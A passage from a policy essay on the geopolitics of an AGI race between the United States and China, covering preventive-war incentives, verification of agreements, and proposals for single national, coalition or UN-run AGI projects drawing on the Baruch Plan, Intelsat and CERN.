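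In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous atomic work and could inspect it. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first, and the talks failed. The American nuclear monopoly gave Washington little influence over Moscow. Stalin tightened his control of eastern Europe, and when he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning but relied on an airlift to supply the city.

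Truman's restraint had practical causes as well as moral ones. The United States had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that the planned attack would kill 2.7 million people without forcing the Soviet Union to surrender or stopping its army from overrunning western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time. In September 1949 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had already tested one.

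The precedent is mildly reassuring about American intentions, but it shows only that a democratic government held back when attacking would have brought serious losses and might have failed. An AGI can be copied, so its owner might not be limited by a small stock of weapons. China has never had a comparable monopoly, so its government has not faced a similar test.

### Why the other side might strike first

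A country that expects to fall permanently behind may want to fight while it still can, even if it would otherwise prefer peace. Suppose American AGI is approaching, and winning a dispute with the United States would be worth 100 to China. A war now would give China a 40% chance of winning and do it 25 worth of damage whether it won or lost, so the war's expected value is 15. China does better by attacking only if it expects less than 15 once the United States has AGI.

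The United States could promise to leave China with 30, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had a decisive advantage. In 1995, Fearon described this problem as a general cause of war. The same problem arises if China leads.

States have considered or carried out attacks on other countries' nuclear programmes. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against China's programme, but Moscow was not interested. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

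Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge a preventive war over AGI unlikely. If one did happen, they think the attacker would more probably be trying to keep a monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one, so the leader would be more likely to attack than the country behind it. Stokes's proposals fit this pattern. He wants the US government to study whether espionage, cyberattacks or air strikes, including strikes on data centres, could stop China from getting AGI first. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, called attacking data centres over what they might do in future "the height of recklessness".

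Sytsma's simulations show why a follower might also feel pressure to act early. Once the leader was five times richer, a medium-strength attempt to hold back both its research and its hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of cases with it. A government that believed in self-improving AI would conclude that it had to act early, whether or not the belief was correct. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller argues that such beliefs matter more for stability than what the technology can do.

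But China might have good reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies pay to develop AGI first, then copy the results and try to put them to better use. Attacking the companies would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private lab.

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would make war more likely. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to AGI, so a quick and fairly open race might be safer. Brundage replies that speed makes developers cut corners and makes accidents more likely. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which competing governments have little reason to offer.

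This pressure is most likely to turn into a crisis over Taiwan, whose factories make around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those that American AI companies use. A blockade would hurt the American projects more than the Chinese ones, since export controls already deny China many of the best chips. If Beijing thought the United States was close to building AGI, it could therefore hope to slow the work by acting against Taiwan, which it already claims. Doing so would also do enormous harm to China. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion.

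A Chinese lead could be just as dangerous. Fearon thinks weapons with better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. Washington might then want to act before those weapons were ready.

### What would make a lead last

Even a country that reached AGI first and avoided a war would not be safe if its rival got there later. Suppose an American AI had a 90% chance of being able to disable China's nuclear command system, and a later Chinese AI had a 5% chance of being able to disable America's. The United States would be far ahead but would still face an unacceptable risk. To remove that risk, it would have to stop China from ever reaching that level or negotiate an agreement it could verify. China would have the same problem if it led.

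Containment would probably have to go well beyond limiting chip sales. The leader would need to find secret projects and stop them for as long as the danger lasted, by sabotage or force if necessary. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that great powers should deter one another by standing ready to sabotage any rival that was about to dominate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a system built on threats of preventive attack and argues instead for mutual restraint and assurance, along with societies that are harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Under their plan, the United States would prepare to withstand whatever AI a rival built, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

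An agreement would be less dangerous than permanent containment, but harder to check than a nuclear treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but military and civilian AI are often the same, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out, also in the RAND and Perry World House collection. An inspector would therefore need to see a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to carry recognisable marks or run on distinct hardware. This might help with drones, but it would do less about an AGI in a civilian laboratory that could design weapons at its owner's request.

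Checking chips might be easier than checking how people use them. If so, Ding thinks, the harm that tighter export controls do to cooperation would matter even more.

Inspectors would also have to work fast. If they had a 20% chance each quarter of discovering a secret project, they would have a 59% chance of finding it within a year. If the project needed only six months to become dangerous, they would have only a 36% chance of finding it in time. Self-improving AI would shorten that period further, so an agreement would need to start limiting projects well before they reached AGI.

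Both governments would have some reason to accept such limits. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds dangers that both sides share, such as misuse and loss of control, to a game-theory model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Fearon sees a common interest in keeping biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, like the interest the United States and the Soviet Union came to share in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The two countries began cooperating on that only after the American nuclear monopoly had ended.

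## Whether the form of the project matters more than the country

One of several American companies could build AGI, or the US government could build it in a single project, alone or with its allies. The United States and China could even share a project through the United Nations. Each arrangement would put different people in charge, and who they are might matter more than which country they come from.

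| Form | Who decides when to train or release a model | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies | Each company, within the law | Regulators, courts and competing companies |
| One national project | The government | Courts, legislators and voters, if the government still obeys them |
| Coalition of democracies | Member governments, by voting | The other members |
| United Nations project | A UN body | Member states, perhaps with vetoes for the great powers |

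### One American project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, compared the first two forms in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They examined how merging the Western projects would affect racing, the concentration of power, and the risk of the models being stolen. Forethought, which published the paper, is an Oxford research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI.

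A merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson thought ending the race might not improve safety much, because the government could regulate separate companies instead. Competition can also encourage care, since companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible. But the companies have weakened their pledges to pause, so this view looks optimistic.

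A single American project could ease the race with China or intensify it. Pooling chips would speed up American work, and a longer lead would leave more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan. More bureaucracy could also slow the American project down, and a government that had created it to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

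In the Oxford model of an AI race, a merger between American companies could make the leader less safe. The leader's safety can be no higher than its lead over any rival divided by that rival's enmity. Suppose the leading American company is 0.05 ahead of another American company, whose enmity is 0.2, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese company, whose enmity is 0.5. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.25. If the two American companies merge, only the Chinese company matters, and the limit rises to 0.4. But if the merger alarms the Chinese company enough to raise its enmity to 1, the limit falls to 0.2, which is lower than before the merger.

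Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because no competing American developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. The project would also be under less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And a president can work much more closely with one project than with five. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but it could later change its mind, whereas competing companies have to sell to the public to survive.

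Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports part of this argument. Anthropic could publicly refuse the government's terms because it was a separate company. But OpenAI made its own deal within hours, so having several companies also let the government get around the refusal.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more government help securing them, but it would also be a more tempting target. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of having a model stolen, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A single project is therefore safer unless its higher profile raises its risk above 27%. Hadshar and Davidson expected a merger to do more to stop criminals than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so.

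Their best guess was that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They were very uncertain about this and listed ways they could be wrong. For example, perhaps only a single project could be secure enough, regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, or China might have too few chips to speed up. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept much more concentration of power to reduce racing.

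Hadshar and Davidson disputed the claim that rising training costs make a merger inevitable. They argued that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, the market would have room for at least two projects. They also suggested ways to stop one company from getting too far ahead. A government could require it to offer competitors cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms).

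They were more confident that the gap between good and bad versions of each arrangement is much larger than the gap between having one project and having several. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly run by a few of the president's associates, or it could have strong limits on its power.

### Safety rules inside a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what a good version of such a project might look like, but takes no position on whether the United States should have one. One clear advantage of a government project would be that its leaders could decide when to pause without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake them.

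Under the plan, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. Any employee could immediately halt a training run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision. An employee who thought a model was unsafe could also take the dispute to a panel, anonymously and through a representative.

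Before each new stage, such as starting to train a model or giving it access to more systems, the developers would have to make a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that going ahead is safe. The project would stop unless a supermajority of the board accepted the safety case, and Congress would give the board's decisions legal force.

Other industries use similar rules. Toyota, for example, lets anyone on a production line stop it. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

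It may be impossible to make a sound safety case for a very advanced model before training it, so Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses will probably be necessary. A single American project could pause without losing to an American competitor, but it could still lose to a Chinese one.

Most of these rules would help a project's leaders avoid losing control of an AI but would do less to protect the public from those leaders. A Chinese project could adopt nearly all of them without giving citizens more power. In the United States, the board would be the main protection, and it would work only if the president obeyed it. A president who removed its members, as Trump did at the FTC, would face no other American project with comparable AI.

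### A coalition led by the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill, proposes a way to stop any one government from having that much control. The United States would found a project with its intelligence-sharing partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that make essential equipment or materials for chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). These nine countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. MacAskill assumed that Washington would not accept China as a founder, but he left Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

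The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI, using training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research anywhere else. MacAskill divided ownership as follows:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders combined | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
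| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Countries' votes would depend on their shares, while companies and individuals would have no vote. The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the approval of two-thirds of the founders.

The first of these requirements might not restrain the United States at all. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the reserved shares carried no votes, the founders would have all the votes and the United States would have 52 of the 67, or 78%. The second requirement is stronger, because six of the nine founders would have to agree. But MacAskill's draft treaty includes only the first, so the United States could make even the major decisions alone.

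MacAskill also proposed physical safeguards in case a member broke the rules. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically possible, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to cooperate to unlock them. He acknowledged that the United States might not accept the switches. Without them, an American government could seize the data centres on its own soil and ignore the vote.

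Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they trained no frontier models without permission and did not attack members. In return, they would get cheap access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the reserved 10% of profits. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If the project earned $1 trillion and every country qualified, Nigeria would get about $1.7 billion, or $7 per person. The United States would get $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, but it would have paid for just over half of the project.

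MacAskill tentatively preferred this plan to a purely American project because the other governments could resist a president who tried to use AGI to become a dictator. He also hoped the members would be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. He thought a coalition would race less than private companies and probably have better security, but might innovate more slowly and would concentrate more power. This last drawback led Hadshar and Davidson to oppose a merger.

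The hope of a large lead is the weakest part of the plan. The United States already has most of the world's high-end AI compute, so the allies could add little more. They could contribute more by refusing to sell chipmaking equipment to China. They could also threaten to withhold it from the United States, which is one reason MacAskill thinks Washington might agree to share control. He admits such threats seem unlikely today, but expects countries to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close.

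MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less dramatically than he had feared, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for such an unusual project. Forethought doesn't currently plan to pursue the idea further.

### What Intelsat and CERN shared

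MacAskill's model was Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States chose to share a system it could have built alone, because it wanted to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and gain influence in developing countries. Imposing a system on other countries would have undermined both aims.

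Members invested money and earned a return, and an American company managed the system for the first 15 years. Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it used international telephone lines, which gave the United States about 60% at first and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decisions, the United States also needed allies with another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

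Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. To get a quick agreement on favourable terms, the United States had promised to renegotiate later, and it kept that promise. From 1973 its share of the votes could not exceed 40%.

MacAskill's draft treaty contains a similar promise to renegotiate within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But in the 1960s the American advantage in satellites was expected to shrink. If AGI instead increased the American advantage, the United States would have less reason to keep its promise and its allies would have less power to insist on it.

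Within a month of Congress approving the plan in 1962, American officials decided to exclude the United Nations and developing countries from the talks on Intelsat's first agreement. They feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that poorer countries would demand equal votes. Many developing countries joined later. They benefited when competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices, because its rules barred it from charging poor countries more than rich ones.

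Those countries also had some bargaining power from the start. The satellites needed radio frequencies, which an international body allocated, with one vote per country. They also needed ground stations, which each country had to build or allow on its territory. Few countries could withhold anything comparable from an AGI project.

CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, divides power more equally. Each member has one vote, and the members try to reach consensus, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Countries outside CERN had little reason to want a veto, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to share its results. In 1993 CERN made the software for the World Wide Web free for anyone to use. The members of an AGI project would be far less willing to publish their results.

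The United States and China already share one large scientific project, ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in France. The European Union has about 45% of the votes, and the other six members, which also include Russia and India, have about 9% each. Many important decisions must be unanimous. ITER began in 2007 and is not due to start research operations until 2034. Its members could put up with the delays because none of them expected a rival to gain power over them through fusion.

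### A United Nations project and the Baruch Plan

The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025), from a network of futures researchers, calls for a special session of the UN General Assembly that would lead to an International AGI Agency. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international body should build AGI itself. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with member states banning all other projects and sharing the benefits.

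A UN project would be more legitimate than MacAskill's coalition, as he accepts, and more likely to include China. But neither of the UN's main voting systems suits such a project. In the General Assembly each country has one vote, so an Icelander would have nearly 900 times as much influence as an American. Powerful countries tolerate this partly because they can ignore most of the Assembly's resolutions. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them, so a project under the council could stop whenever one of these countries objected. The other 188 UN members would have no veto.

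MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that expanding a large coalition to include everyone would add fairly little. Moving from one dictator to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten. This is a good argument for preferring a coalition to a dictator, but it is less persuasive about the second step because it treats every tenfold increase as equally important. The second step would give a voice to more than 7 billion people, who could lose a great deal if they were left out.

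In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition. Including every country might therefore make the project less democratic. But the United States would have more votes than all the other members combined, and its democracy ratings have recently fallen.

The closest anyone has come to putting such a technology under the UN was in 1946, when the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal wrote the first version, in which an international authority would own all uranium mines and carry out all dangerous work itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the agreement collapsed. MacAskill proposes distributing data centres for the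 same reason.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN, made it much less attractive to Moscow by adding swift punishment for violators, which no Security Council member could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources first, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process, losing little. Under the Soviet counterproposal, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, and each country would have punished its own violators.

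Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that even allies such as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had privately complained about American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate decision. Ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission eventually voted for his proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The ten votes made no difference because Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

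Better terms might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe consider its failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes would each have been enough. The two governments distrusted each other, Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and by the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them, which is a much weaker role than the original committee wanted.

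A coalition to build AGI could repeat the mistake of the Baruch Plan. China would have to stop training its own frontier models to be a member in good standing, and would then depend on promises from a project that the United States largely controlled. Beijing could not enforce those promises if the project succeeded.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes the idea that, once AI passed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on how to manage what followed. A month is about a third of the current American lead, so the United States would be giving something up first, which might make the offer more believable than Baruch's. But a month is very little time to agree on treaties.

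### Comparing accountability with nationality

Hadshar and Davidson compared different versions of a Western project, so their conclusion does not show that a project's form matters more than its country. Suppose an AGI project that courts, voters or other governments can restrain is worth 1, and one that nobody outside its leadership can restrain is worth 0.3, in either country. Suppose also that a Chinese project would certainly be the second kind, while an American project would be the first kind with probability q.

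The American project is then worth 0.7q more than the Chinese one. The difference between the countries is 0.56 if q is 0.8 and 0.14 if q is 0.2. The difference between an accountable and an unaccountable American project is 0.7 in both cases. Under these assumptions, the form of the project matters more, because the country affects the outcome only by changing the chance of accountability.

That result depends on unaccountable rulers being equally bad in both countries. If an unaccountable American project were worth 0.4 and a Chinese one 0.2, then with q at 0.8 the gap between the countries would be 0.68, larger than the 0.6 gap between the accountable and unaccountable American projects. So someone who thinks even an unchecked American government would be much better than the CCP can reasonably care more about the country than about the form of the project.

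Chinese projects could also differ from one another. A project that answered to the party's collective leadership would be harder for a single ruler to abuse than one that answered only to Xi. But China could not adopt the most accountable forms of project without political change. The United States could, though Americans would have to choose those forms and then keep them in place.

An American project that fully answered to Americans could still ignore Nigerians, so it might be worth only 0.5 to a Nigerian, compared with 0.3 for an unaccountable project. If enforceable rights to use the AI and share its profits then raised the value to 0.8, those rights would matter more to Nigerians than the project's accountability to Americans.
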